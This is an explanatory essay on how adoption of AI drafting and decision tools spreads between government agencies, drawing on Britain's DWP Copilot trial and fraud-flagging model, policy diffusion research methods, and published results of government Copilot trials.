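# How AI adoption spreads between government agencies and what that predicts for oversight

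## Government agencies, the AI tools they use and what oversight means

Policy diffusion is the influence of one government's choices on the later choices of others. Political scientists have studied it for decades in smoking bans and pension reforms, and it also applies to the artificial intelligence (AI) that government agencies have adopted since 2023. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, uses the two main types of tool: an office assistant that drafts emails for staff and a model that flags benefit claims for possible fraud.

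### Drafting tools and decision tools

The office assistant is Microsoft 365 Copilot, a chatbot that works inside Microsoft's office programs. From October 2024 to March 2025, DWP gave paid licences to 3,549 staff in its central offices, who used it mostly to summarise documents and meetings, draft emails and search for internal information. DWP (2026) estimated an average saving of 19 minutes a day. That figure needs some caution because the licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, staff reported their own savings, and nobody took measurements before the trial began. Users found Copilot's text a useful starting point but thought it still needed a human editor. Copilot is a drafting tool, meaning AI that writes or edits text that officials then issue, such as letters, reports, rules or bills.

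New claimants of Universal Credit, a benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment, and the flagging model checks these requests for fraud. According to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model was trained on the outcomes of past requests and estimates the probability that each new one is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the information and approves or declines them. The employee does not see the score or know that a model picked the case. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so that being sent a case is not in itself a reason for suspicion. The model is a decision tool, meaning AI that scores, ranks, flags or decides cases about people or organisations.

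DWP stresses that a human makes every decision, but the model determines which requests the human sees, and legitimate claimants whom it flags wait a median of one day longer for their money. A definition that covered only fully automatic decisions would leave out most of what matters here. Drafting tools and decision tools can also overlap in use. When a caseworker asks Copilot to summarise a claimant's file and then acts on the summary, the drafting tool is serving partly as a decision tool.

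For 2025, 41 US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). They labeled 445 of these high-impact, which means the AI's output is the principal basis for a consequential decision and minimum safeguards apply. The label doesn't cover every decision tool, and agencies have some discretion in applying it. Between 2024 and 2025 they removed 32 uses from the stricter category, more than half of them on the ground that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. A model that flags cases for a human to review could be removed for the same reason.

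Vetting is testing and reviewing a tool for its intended use before relying on it. A default is the setting, template, classification or routine that applies unless someone acts to change it. DWP's evaluation partly vetted the paid version of Copilot. It did not cover the free version, which the department had made available to all staff in April 2025, nine months before the evaluation came out. The advances model changed a different kind of default. DWP used to require every claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it paid an advance. Now it can approve a request automatically unless the model or another fraud control flags it.

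### What oversight consists of

Oversight is the rules, records, reviews, audits, appeals and courts that let others check how a tool is used. Vetting is different because the agency does the checking itself, and it can test a tool thoroughly without anyone outside knowing. The advances model, which DWP launched in 2021, has now been subject to all of these forms of oversight.

The first confirmation that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was using machine learning to detect fraud came in July 2022, from its annual accounts and a National Audit Office report, according to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* (2022). In 2024, the government told departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools. DWP published its record for the model in December 2025 but withheld 17 fields, according to Trendall's *What is the cost of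 DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026). The department says the details could help fraudsters, which is a fair worry. But the publication rule is guidance, not law. Someone who disputes the same exemption under the Freedom of Information Act can make a complaint that leads to an enforceable decision, but no such route exists for these records. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, sees a risk of departments "marking their own homework".

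A few months earlier, DWP's own review, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), had compared how often the model flagged each group of claimants with how often staff then rejected the flagged requests. If the model were identifying fraud well, the two rates would rise and fall together. But the model flagged some age groups more often even though staff found fewer of those flags correct. It also flagged non-UK nationals more often, although staff rejected their flagged requests no more often than those of UK nationals. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as it expected, promised to retrain it and kept using it. Age was the only legally protected characteristic the analysts could test, and they did not examine race or sex, because too few flagged claimants had answered the optional equality questions.

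The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, then looked at the nationality question and closed its inquiry in August 2026 without further action. Its published explanation, *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), relies partly on classified information that DWP shared with IMA staff, so the public cannot fully check the conclusion.

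DWP told the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff went on to reject. The savings figure had not been public before, unlike DWP's report that the model is about three times better than random selection at finding fraud. Both can be true, because a tool can do much better than random selection and still catch little fraud.

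*Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks from publication. Appeals are the weakest part of oversight. A claimant can appeal against a refusal, as with any payment decision, but there is no separate process for challenging the model's flag. To protect claimants from prejudice, the employee who reviews a request does not know whether a model picked it. The claimant is therefore unlikely to find out either, which keeps the model's role out of the appeal.

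### Who influences whom

Agencies within one government often borrow rules from each other. In *Regulatory Diffusion*, the law professors Nou and Nyarko compared the text of US federal rules and found that the share of paragraphs copied from earlier rules rose from under 3 percent in 2000 to over 10 percent in 2020. In one case, 21 agencies adopted most of the Department of Education's rules on sex discrimination two decades after it had written them.

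Cities and states also watch their neighbours. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, tracked antismoking laws across the 675 largest US cities. Higher levels of government can also pressure lower ones. States raised their drinking ages under the threat of losing federal highway money, and a state can simply forbid its cities to act. In *Bottom-Up Federalism*, Shipan and Volden found that antismoking laws also spread from cities to state governments, though this depended on how professional the state legislature was and how strong the state's health advocates were. Countries copy one another too, sometimes without checking the text. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, recounts how Venezuela's legislators copied Mexico's tax blacklist, which included Venezuela.

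Most of this research concerns legislatures, which vote in public and can take up almost any subject. An agency has a legal mandate that legislators wrote and a budget that others approve, and its superiors can give it orders. But it can buy licences for a tool or switch on a feature without a vote, so its choices are harder to see and to date than a statute.

Besides following orders from Congress or the President, agencies copy one another because lobbyists offer several of them the same wording, because they want to learn from an agency that has already met the problem, and because they lack time, according to The Regulatory Review's *Analyzing Regulatory Diffusion* (2023). Copying jumped in 2017, when many agencies were short of staff. A short-staffed office has good reason to welcome software that another office has already set up.

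Who runs an agency can also affect what it adopts. Unlike legislators, who usually come from the place they represent, a police chief may come from anywhere. Teodoro (2009) surveyed police chiefs and water utility managers and found that those hired from another organisation were more likely to introduce professionally fashionable innovations than those promoted from within. Ideas also spread through professional associations, which bring together officials from many governments, and through officials moving between states, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024).

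### The four causes of policy diffusion

Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, define diffusion between countries as policy decisions "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". The same definition works for cities and agencies, and it excludes coincidence. If fifty cities buy chatbots in one year because the price fell, each may have decided independently, which would not be diffusion.

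Researchers usually group the causes of AI adoption spreading between agencies into four categories. Suppose a mid-sized city is considering a chatbot to answer residents' questions about permits and rubbish collection.

Learning means deciding whether to adopt a tool based on another government's results. For example, city officials might ask a neighbouring government how often its chatbot gave wrong answers, and use the reply to decide whether to buy one.

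Emulation means adopting a tool to resemble a larger or more admired government, regardless of the results. For example, a city might buy a chatbot because the state's largest city has one and the mayor wants to look just as modern. Shipan and Volden call this imitation and compare it to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did.

Competition occurs when a government adopts something, or holds back, because of what it could gain from or lose to rival governments. A city may adopt a chatbot for permit questions because it fears that builders will take their projects to a suburb where one answers them overnight. It may also delay strict rules on chatbots to avoid driving technology firms to a neighboring city.

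Under coercion, a higher authority orders the choice, pays for it or forbids the alternative. The state might offer a grant that the city can spend only on a chatbot, or ban cities from using chatbots for housing advice.

Scholars disagree about whether coercion belongs on the list. Gilardi would reserve the term "diffusion" for influence between equals, and Gilardi (2016) reports a consensus on only the other three mechanisms. Leaving coercion out may work for legislatures, but agencies routinely take orders, so an account of their choices without it would miss much of what drives them.

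The causes also overlap. Shipan and Volden point out that a neighbour's smoking ban is both a source of evidence and a possible threat to local trade. The same is true of a neighbour's chatbot. A city that learned and a city that emulated look the same from outside because both now have a chatbot, but only the first has any idea of the chatbot's error rate. Learning can also lead a government to drop a policy. Batten School's *New Research Confirms States' Likelihood to Learn From One Another's Failures* reports research by Volden which found that US states abandon policies that have failed elsewhere, but only where the legislature is highly professional.

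### Tools, practices and rules

A government that follows another may copy its software, its practices or its rules. Practices are what staff do with the software, such as hiding the model's score from the employee who decides. Rules are obligations such as publishing a record or testing for unequal treatment. A government can copy one of these without the others. A second benefits agency could install a model just like DWP's but display the score in red at the top of each file, and its claimants would face a quite different system.

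There is some reason to expect the three to move at different speeds. Gilardi draws on the political scientist Kurt Weyland's distinction between a ready-made model, such as Chile's private pensions, which other countries can adopt with few changes, and a loose principle, such as universal health coverage, which each country carries out in its own way. A software licence is about as ready-made as a policy can be, whereas "keep a human in charge" is a principle that agencies can follow well or badly.

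Written rules also spread easily, as the copied paragraphs Nou and Nyarko found show, but agencies don't necessarily carry them out. Gilardi cites research on labour rights in which trade with stricter countries changed a country's laws more than how it applied them. If AI follows that pattern, an agency could have the tool and a respectable set of rules on paper well before it has a careful practice. DWP was using its model in 2021 and published a record of it four years later, under pressure from auditors, campaigners and MPs. Many of the agencies that adopt such tools next will have fewer people watching them. Which spreads fastest between agencies, the tools, the rules or careful practice, and how far behind are the others?

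## How researchers test whether one government's choice influences another's

To measure how fast tools, rules or careful practice spread between agencies, researchers must first show that one agency's choice influenced another's. A city that buys a chatbot a year after its neighbour may have followed the neighbour, or its officials may have wanted one all along. Officials seldom record which, so political scientists usually try to infer the answer from the order in which governments adopted.

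### Event history analysis

The usual method is event history analysis, which estimates the chance that a government that has not yet adopted a policy will do so in a given year. Frances Berry and William Berry introduced it to the field in 1990 with a study of state lotteries, according to Mallinson and Jansa (2025) in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?* Earlier researchers had explained adoption by a state's own circumstances or by what its neighbours did, but seldom by both. Berry and Berry found that states were more likely to start a lottery if bordering states had one, and also if their own finances were poor.

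The researcher begins with the governments that could adopt but haven't yet, known as the risk set. Suppose 100 cities have no chatbot at the start of 2023 and 5 buy one that year. The yearly chance of adopting, or hazard, is 5 percent. Those 5 cities then leave the risk set, since only first adoptions count. In 2024, 19 of the remaining 95 buy one, which is 20 percent, and in 2025 another 19 of the remaining 76 do, which is 25 percent. The hazard rises even though the number of new adopters stays the same, because fewer cities are left. Cities that still have no chatbot when the study ends stay in the risk set throughout, and each year they went without one counts as evidence.

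Each city gets one row of data for every year it remains at risk of adopting. The row records whether the city adopted that year (1 or 0), along with facts about the city and other governments at the start of the year, so any neighbour's choice it includes came before the city's own.

The researcher then relates the chance to those facts through odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 20 percent chance is odds of 0.25, or one to four. Tripling those odds gives 0.75, which is a chance of 43 percent and not 60. In a logit model, the most common version, the researcher assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds is a simple sum:

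ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁ × learning + b₂ × competition + b₃ × emulation + b₄ × coercion + c × controls + year

Here p is the chance that a given city adopts in a given year, and a is a constant. The controls are the city's own features, such as its income, and the year term lets the general level of adoption vary over time. A computer finds the weights (the b's and c's) that best fit the actual adoptions. Raising a variable by one unit adds its b to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by exp(b), so a variable whose b is zero makes no difference.

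### Antismoking laws in 675 cities

Most earlier studies had tested one cause at a time, often by checking whether neighbours mattered. Shipan and Volden tried to separate all four causes. They tracked three kinds of law from 1975 to 2000 in every US city that had at least 50,000 people in 2000. The laws limited smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. For each kind of law, the data had one row per city per year until the city passed it. On average, a city had about a 1.5 percent chance of passing a given law in a given year.

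The researchers needed a way to measure each cause. For learning, they used the share of the state's population that already lived in places with the law, reasoning that the more people a law affects, the more there is to learn from it. For competition, they divided the total population of cities within ten miles that lacked the law by the city's own population. Ten miles is about as far as diners will travel for a meal. If neither a small town nor a neighboring city five times its size limits smoking in restaurants, the town scores 5 and the city 0.2, because the town has far more customers to lose relative to its size.

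They measured emulation by whether the nearest larger city in the same state already had the law (for Oakland, that is San Francisco). They measured coercion by whether the state had passed a similar law and whether it had banned or limited local laws on the subject (preemption). These measures cover only coercion that stops a city from acting, so state orders and grants that push cities to adopt would need another variable.

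The researchers first estimated each cause in a separate equation. When the share of a state's residents living under the law rose by 10 percentage points, a city's odds of adopting it rose by 49 percent (the coefficient on learning was 3.98 for a rise from 0 to 100 percent). Adoption by a larger neighbour roughly tripled a city's odds, which would raise the average yearly chance of adoption from 1.5 percent to about 4.4 percent. State preemption cut the odds by 94 percent (coefficient −2.80). The small town that scored 5 on competition had odds about 19 percent lower than if its big neighbour already had the law.

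Testing each cause alone is crude because the causes overlap. A city whose larger neighbour has a smoking law is probably also in a state where many other places have one. Shipan and Volden therefore put all four causes in one equation, then reran it with the figures from two years earlier to see which effects lasted. The percentages below follow from their coefficients.

| Cause and measure | Change in odds, each cause alone | All causes together | All together, two years later |
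|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: 10 points more of the state's population lives under the law | +49% | +38% | +28% |
| Competition: nearby population without the law rises by one standard deviation | −33% | −26% | −21% |
| Emulation: nearest larger city has the law | roughly triple | +58% | +28% |
| Coercion: state has a similar law | −26% | −29% | −34% |
| Coercion: state bans or limits local laws | −94% | −94% | −94% |

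The estimated effect of emulation shrank most, by more than half, once the equation included the other causes, mainly learning. Much of what looked like copying a larger neighbour was therefore a response to the whole state. The remaining effect is uncertain, with a margin of error running from about 16 percent higher odds to about double the odds. After two years it had fallen by almost half again and was barely distinguishable from zero, while the effects of learning and competition had each fallen by less than a quarter. Shipan and Volden had predicted this difference. Officials who want to look like the leading city do it soon or find another way to resemble it, whereas evidence that a law works stays useful, and a rival's advantage lasts as long as the rival's policy does.

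State bans on local rules had the largest effect by far, and the other causes hardly changed it. Cities may still hurry to act before a ban arrives. North Carolina gave its localities three months to pass their own smoking rules before its preemption law took effect. They passed 89, compared with 16 in all the years before.

Larger cities seemed better at using other governments' experience. When one more percent of the state's population came under a law, the odds of adoption rose by 3.2 percent for a city of 50,000 and by 4.7 percent for a city of 500,000. Smaller cities were more influenced by larger neighbours, whose adoption raised the odds by 59 percent for a city of 50,000 and 34 percent for a city of 500,000. That effect vanished at a population of about 1.2 million, and the effect of fear of losing trade to neighbours vanished at about 147,000. State coercion affected large and small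 cities alike. Small agencies may well be in the same position with AI, with little capacity to judge another agency's results and a strong temptation to buy whatever a larger agency has. But the study left out places with fewer than 50,000 people, where this disadvantage would presumably be greatest.

The measure of learning is the weakest part of the design because it records only how many people live under a law, not what the law did. Shipan and Volden call it an opportunity to learn. They defend it by arguing that antismoking laws were eventually clear successes, since cities rarely repealed them and health researchers found that they reduced smoking. They concede that without evidence of success, it is harder to say what cities learned. Most government AI tools lack that evidence, so researchers could learn almost nothing from a count of earlier buyers about whether anyone looked at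 error rates.

They also looked only within state borders, so they counted Cleveland as Toledo's nearest larger city, although Detroit, in Michigan, is closer. This simplification is reasonable for laws that states can forbid, but less so for software that a city official might hear about at a national conference.

### Adopting together without influence

The main objection to all such studies is that governments facing the same problem at the same time may make the same choice without influencing one another. A related objection dates to 1889, when the statistician Francis Galton commented on a paper that compared marriage laws among many peoples. As Gilardi recounts, Galton asked whether some of the customs were "duplicate copies of the same original". He worried that researchers would mistake copies for independent cases, while researchers who study diffusion risk the opposite error.

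ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was a clear common shock. Officials everywhere saw the same product in the same weeks, and many had the same backlog of letters to write. If two neighbouring counties bought drafting tools in 2024, the release might explain both purchases, even if neither county influenced the other.

The year term in the equation deals with part of this, because it absorbs any shock that raises every government's odds by the same proportion. But a shock rarely hits everyone equally, and the governments most exposed to it are often neighbours. Suppose half of all cities have a strong technology department and half a weak one, and that cities sit in pairs of the same type. After ChatGPT comes out, each strong city has a 40 percent chance a year of buying a chatbot and each weak city a 5 percent chance, whatever anyone else does. In the second year, among cities that have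 not yet bought one, those whose neighbour bought in the first year have a 34 percent chance of buying, and the others have a 15 percent chance. The odds are almost three times as high, about the size of the effect that Shipan and Volden found for a larger neighbour on its own, even though no city in this example has influenced another. The neighbour's purchase only indicates which type of city this is. Controlling for the strength of the technology department would remove the false effect, but only if the researcher had measured it.

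The emulation variable is especially vulnerable to confounding by shared shocks. If a larger city reacts to a shock first because it has more staff, and its smaller neighbour reacts a little later, the data will show a neighbour effect that is strong at first and soon fades. Shipan and Volden interpret this same pattern as emulation.

Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) express the objection as a mathematical model in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*. Each government chooses between its existing policy, whose effectiveness it knows, and a new one, whose effectiveness it doesn't know until somebody tries it. Everyone knows how liberal or conservative each policy is. A government that tries the new policy in the first of two periods can keep or drop it in the second. In one version of the model governments learn only from their own experience, while in the other they also learn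 from each other.

Even in the isolated version, where governments can't watch each other, adoption is far from random. Strongly liberal or conservative governments choose by ideology, while moderate ones will try a policy and go back to the old one if it turns out badly. Like-minded governments therefore act alike, and policies that work last longer than policies that fail. Scholars had taken such patterns as evidence of diffusion, but Volden and colleagues concluded that independent governments could have produced much of that evidence. The two versions differ in that fewer governments experiment early when they can watch others, because each has a reason to let others take the risk. But a government waiting for its neighbour's results looks the same in the data as one that isn't interested.

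They also wrote that, despite decades of study, systematic evidence of governments learning from one another was limited. Gilardi (2010) thought this might be too pessimistic, but agreed that the evidence usually could not distinguish learning from competition and emulation.

A standard regression can find influence between governments that ignore each other, as Adam (2016) showed with a simulation in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*. Adam placed 49 imaginary states on a grid and let each choose ten times between two policies, one twice as effective as the other. In some runs states learned only from their own results, and in others mainly from their neighbours'. When every state saw exactly how well a policy worked, the regression found a neighbour effect only where there was one. When Adam added random error to what the states saw, as real officials would experience it, the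 regression also found a highly significant neighbour effect among states that ignored their neighbours. The coefficient was 2.22, compared with 2.81 among states that did learn from each other. According to Adam, this error is most likely when a large share of governments adopt within a short time, as may well be the case with drafting tools, because clusters on the map are then almost inevitable.

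A similar shock came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Within two months, the governments of leading cities such as Beijing and Shenzhen were using generative AI, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025) reported that senior figures in several cities, including the Communist Party chief of Zhengzhou, told their staff to use DeepSeek. National leaders were also encouraging local governments to speed up AI deployment, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes. The new product, the pressure from national leaders and the example of the biggest cities all arrived within weeks of one another, so the order of adoption cannot show which of them influenced Zhengzhou.

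### Remedies and their limits

The objection means that the order of adoption is weak evidence of diffusion, not that diffusion is rare. Researchers have looked for stronger evidence, but this work is incomplete. In *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, Matthews and Boehmke (2026) reviewed 25 years of the journal *State Politics & Policy Quarterly* and found 79 articles on how policies spread or why states adopt them. Thirty of these articles had no measure of influence between governments.

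One remedy is to study pairs of governments, using a method called dyadic event history analysis. Each row of data represents a pair in a given year, and the researcher tests whether government B moved towards government A's policy. The data can include features of their relationship, such as whether they share a border, an ideology or an energy market. However, two similar governments that respond separately to the same shock will also converge.

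Researchers can also combine many policies. A single policy may offer only two or three dozen adoptions among hundreds of rows, so pooling policies provides more data. The simplest version requires assuming that all the policies spread in the same way, which is implausible for policies as different as a chatbot and a tax credit. More flexible models relax this assumption. Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke (2014) used 187 policies to infer a network of which US states persistently follow which others. A single shock is unlikely to explain a pattern that recurs across so many subjects. But a rich state that always adopts early for its own reasons might still look like a leader, even if no other state is following it.

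The best evidence comes from traces that only influence could leave. Researchers have measured how much of a state's bill repeats the wording of earlier bills, and which other states' rulings a supreme court cites. Venezuela copied Mexico's tax blacklist without removing itself from the list, which is proof of influence because no shared problem would lead a country to blacklist itself. But two governments with the same wording may both have taken it from a third party, such as a lobbyist. A chatbot has no legislative text to compare, although an agency's rules for using it might provide text that researchers could compare.

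Researchers can also ask officials directly. Sean Nicholson-Crotty and Sanya Carley surveyed state legislators and agency officials about which states they look to on energy policy. Matthews and Boehmke report that most of the connections officials named predicted adoption, even after allowing for shared borders and ideology. This method suits agencies well because it doesn't depend on public votes. Its weakness is that officials may prefer to remember weighing the evidence rather than following another state.

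Adam suggests testing for influence by looking at policy reversals. In the noisy simulation, independent states changed policy twice in only 4 cases out of 4,900, while around six in ten of the states that learned from neighbours changed policy two or three times. So a government that adopts, drops and readopts a policy under the same leadership is probably reacting to others. Standard event history data omit these reversals, because a government leaves the data set as soon as it adopts. Applying the test to AI would require knowing when agencies stopped using a tool as well as when they started.

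Finally, the result can depend on how many governments have adopted a policy when researchers run the test. Mallinson and Jansa took 83 policies that at least 42 US states eventually adopted and re-estimated the same model as the number of adopters grew. With fewer than about 20 adopters, the estimated effect of neighbours was unstable, sometimes switching from positive to negative. It reached statistical significance at any point for only 22 of the 83 policies, and for some of those it gained and lost significance even late in the process. Yet early studies that Mallinson and Jansa have peer-reviewed sometimes included only 8 to 12 adoptions out of a possible 50. One published finding, that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, disappeared when the same researchers added later years.

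Mallinson and Jansa offer no universal minimum number of adopters, and their figures concern the 50 states. But taken with Adam's result, their figures imply that researchers have only a short time to test for influence when a tool spreads quickly. Early on, there are too few adopters for a stable estimate, and soon afterwards there are so many that clusters appear whether or not governments influenced each other.

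### Studies of government technology and AI

No published study seems to have used event history or network analysis to test whether one agency's adoption of an AI drafting tool or decision tool made another agency more likely to adopt one. The nearest work either covers government technology without measuring influence or covers AI laws and guidance instead of tools.

In a 2002 study, M. J. Moon found that larger cities and those run by an appointed manager were more likely to have a website. Surveys on police technology have linked the use of body-worn cameras to a department's size and region. These results help identify which governments tend to adopt a technology first, but not whether others followed them.

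Quantitative models of AI's spread are scarce, according to *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026). The few it lists cover patents, the staff and students of one university, a financial company, and more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

US state legislation has attracted more attention. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports a preliminary finding that neighbouring states' AI laws significantly predict a state's own, and likens this to keeping up with the Joneses. That comparison describes emulation, but learning, competition or alarm at the same headlines could produce the same result. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi said that states' adoption of AI policy follows the economic cycle. A boom or recession affects many states at once, so a study could also mistake its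 effects for the influence of neighbours. Mallinson and Jansa cite the research on state AI laws as a case where nobody can yet know how far the spread has progressed, and Mallinson is an author of one of the early studies.

Schools offer a better test. Oregon published the first state guidance on AI in schools in August 2023, California followed a month later, and 33 more states and Puerto Rico have done so since. An earlier researcher attributed the documents' shared vocabulary to diffusion, but people writing about a new technology tend to use the same few words anyway. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) instead traces which sources each state's guidance cites, which can distinguish a state that drew on Oregon's document from two states that both drew on the same outside organisation. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector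 AI Registers* (2026) similarly warns that governments' public lists of AI tools may look alike only because they deal with the same administrative problems.

Event history analysis is also hard to apply to AI tools because it needs a single date of adoption. An agency may have bought licences in March, switched the feature on for everyone in June and had staff using a free version since the previous year. US federal agencies report their AI uses only once a year, so an agency that started in January and another that copied it in November would appear to have started at the same time. Researchers have used months and even days instead of years for other policies, but only where governments published the dates. For now, an agency's purchasing files and the officials involved are better sources on why it bought an AI tool than the order in which agencies adopted.

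## Whether agencies learn from earlier adopters' results

Learning is the only one of the four causes of diffusion that favours tools that work. Several governments have now published results from their own AI trials, which later buyers can consult.

### Three conditions for learning

Shipan and Volden (2021), in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, argue that governments can learn from each other's policies only if they can observe experiments elsewhere, have time to see the results, and have policymakers with the incentive and expertise to judge them. Without these conditions, governments may rely on competition, imitation and coercion, and bad policies can spread as easily as good ones. They define a good policy roughly as one that does more good than harm by the adopting government's standards, so the same tool may suit one agency but not another.

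Shipan and Volden illustrate the argument with state responses to COVID-19 in 2020. California ordered its residents to stay at home in March, and by 2 April thirty-eight states had statewide orders. Governors had little evidence about whether the orders would work or what form they should take, and no time to collect any. Mask mandates spread more slowly. A few states required masks in April while others watched. One study estimated that the mandates in fifteen states had prevented between 230,000 and 450,000 cases, and by August most states had a mandate. Some governors who had opposed mandates changed their minds after seeing the results elsewhere. Shipan and Volden acknowledge that the evidence was not the only thing that had changed, since prominent Republicans had also begun to endorse masks in June.

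AI tools ought to be more like masks than stay-at-home orders, because agencies have time to learn from earlier adopters. No epidemic forces a benefits office to buy a chatbot this month, and if it waits a year, it can read about the results at agencies that bought one sooner.

### What earlier adopters have published

From 30 September to 31 December 2024, Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), the central technology team, gave Copilot licences to 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies. Towards the end, it asked them how much time they saved on an average day, in bands from less than 5 minutes to more than an hour. GDS's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, calculated by taking the middle of each band and counting the top one as 60 minutes. It also reports that 82 percent of users did not want to go back to working without Copilot.

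Only 7,115 people answered the survey, and those who liked Copilot may have been more likely to reply. If everyone who didn't answer had saved nothing, the average would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, but the true figure could be well below 26 minutes. GDS also could not tell what staff did with the time they saved.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, ran its own evaluation of its 1,000 licences. About 70 percent went to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. The department asked licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November 2024, recording every task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long it would have taken without Copilot. Its analysts made two corrections that GDS had not, counting time as lost when people threw away Copilot's output and when they did a task only because they had Copilot. For example,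 15 minutes spent generating a picture for a slide that would otherwise have had none counted as 15 minutes lost.

On this basis the savings were small. They were largest for written work, while scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found no evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement. The evaluators had collected little data on productivity, so this is weak evidence that Copilot failed to raise it. Only 32 percent of licence holders returned a diary, and 22 percent of those had seen Copilot present false information as fact. Some interviewees said they might not review its work thoroughly if they weren't sharing it.

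DWP's trial, which estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day, is a useful third case because the department also surveyed a comparison group. Markson (2026) reports in *Copilot trial* that 73 percent of the trial's users thought the quality of their work had improved. But DWP was also one of the 12 bodies in the GDS experiment. The three reports partly cover the same departments using the same software in the same months, so an agency that reads all three has fewer than three independent results. The Department for Business and Trade also warns that its findings are not comparable with those of other departments, since each chose its own aims and methods. Differences in method alone could explain why one department found a saving of 19 minutes a day and another found no gain in productivity.

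Australia ran its trial earlier, from January to June 2024. More than 2,000 participants from over 50 agencies contributed to the evaluation, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* (2024). Unlike DWP, the agency surveyed staff both before and after they used Copilot. Some participants worried that the public service was becoming dependent on a single supplier, a risk that measuring time saved would not capture.

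Other agencies can observe these experiments, but mostly through the opinions of the people using Copilot. An agency can therefore learn a good deal from the reports about whether its staff would like the tool, but very little about whether a backlog would shrink or how many more letters with mistakes would reach the public.

The results of decision tools are harder to observe. DWP published only part of its record of the advances model, and few agencies publish error rates at all. Even a full set of results might not carry over to other agencies. Copilot is much the same product wherever an agency buys it, but DWP's model learned from DWP's own claimants, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how a similar model would perform on another country's claimants or a different benefit.

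### How long the results stay current

Copilot may be the same everywhere, but it changes quickly. During GDS's three-month experiment, Microsoft renamed the chat application and added Copilot agents, assistants that departments can tailor to their own data. GDS left the agents out of its research because they arrived partway through. Some departments said they had trouble keeping up with the changes.

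Governments take months to publish their results. *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) covers another Department for Business and Trade trial, of an AI assistant built inside government. The department published the report a year and a half after the trial ended.

| Trial | Trial ended | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Copilot | June 2024 | October 2024 | 4 months |
| UK cross-government, Copilot | December 2024 | June 2025 | 5 months |
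| Department for Business and Trade, Copilot | December 2024 | August 2025 | 8 months |
| DWP, Copilot | March 2025 | January 2026 | 10 months |
| Department for Business and Trade, Redbox | March 2025 | September 2026 | 18 months |

Microsoft added OpenAI's GPT-5 to Copilot in August 2025, the month the trade department's evaluation came out. An agency that read the evaluation that autumn and then bought licences would have got a different model from the one evaluated. The newer model was probably better, so the old results may have understated the benefits. But a better model makes different mistakes, and an agency can't assume that the tasks that were safe in 2024 are the ones that are safe now. Results on how staff use such tools should stay valid for longer, because whether people check a draft that nobody else will see probably depends more on them than on the model.

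Even without an emergency, agencies therefore have to choose between adopting a product without evidence and waiting for results that describe last year's version. They could avoid this by publishing short results quickly and repeating the same tests after every major update, but none of these five trials worked that way.

### Whether roll-out followed the results

If agencies were learning, results would determine whether a roll-out went ahead. The trade department withdrew its licences as planned when its pilot ended in December 2024, eight months before it published its doubts about productivity. DWP had already given its staff the free version by the time its evaluation appeared. The published findings could not have influenced either decision, although managers may have seen early results.

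There are some signs of learning. DWP says its study builds on the GDS and trade department reports, and that it wanted future decisions on AI investment to rest on evidence. NHS England, which runs the health service, gave Copilot to 505,000 staff in June 2026, after staff in a 30,000-person trial reported saving 43 minutes a day (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). An official weighing the evidence would still want to know why NHS staff reported saving more than twice as much time as DWP's. Australia's government also ran a trial first, then published a plan in November 2025 to give all public servants access to generative AI.

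The order of events alone does not show that the results mattered, since these governments might have gone ahead anyway. A trial whose poor result stopped a planned roll-out would be much better evidence, but none of these trials had that outcome.

The incentives also favoured adoption. GDS described its experiment as part of a government initiative to drive AI adoption, so the team measuring the benefits was also supposed to promote the product. When the government reported the findings to Parliament, it called the experiment a "landmark" that showed its "bold commitment" to new technology, and described the experiment's methodology as "robust" (UK Parliament, *AI in Government*, 2025). A minister who has told Parliament this will find it awkward to announce a year later that the savings were not real.

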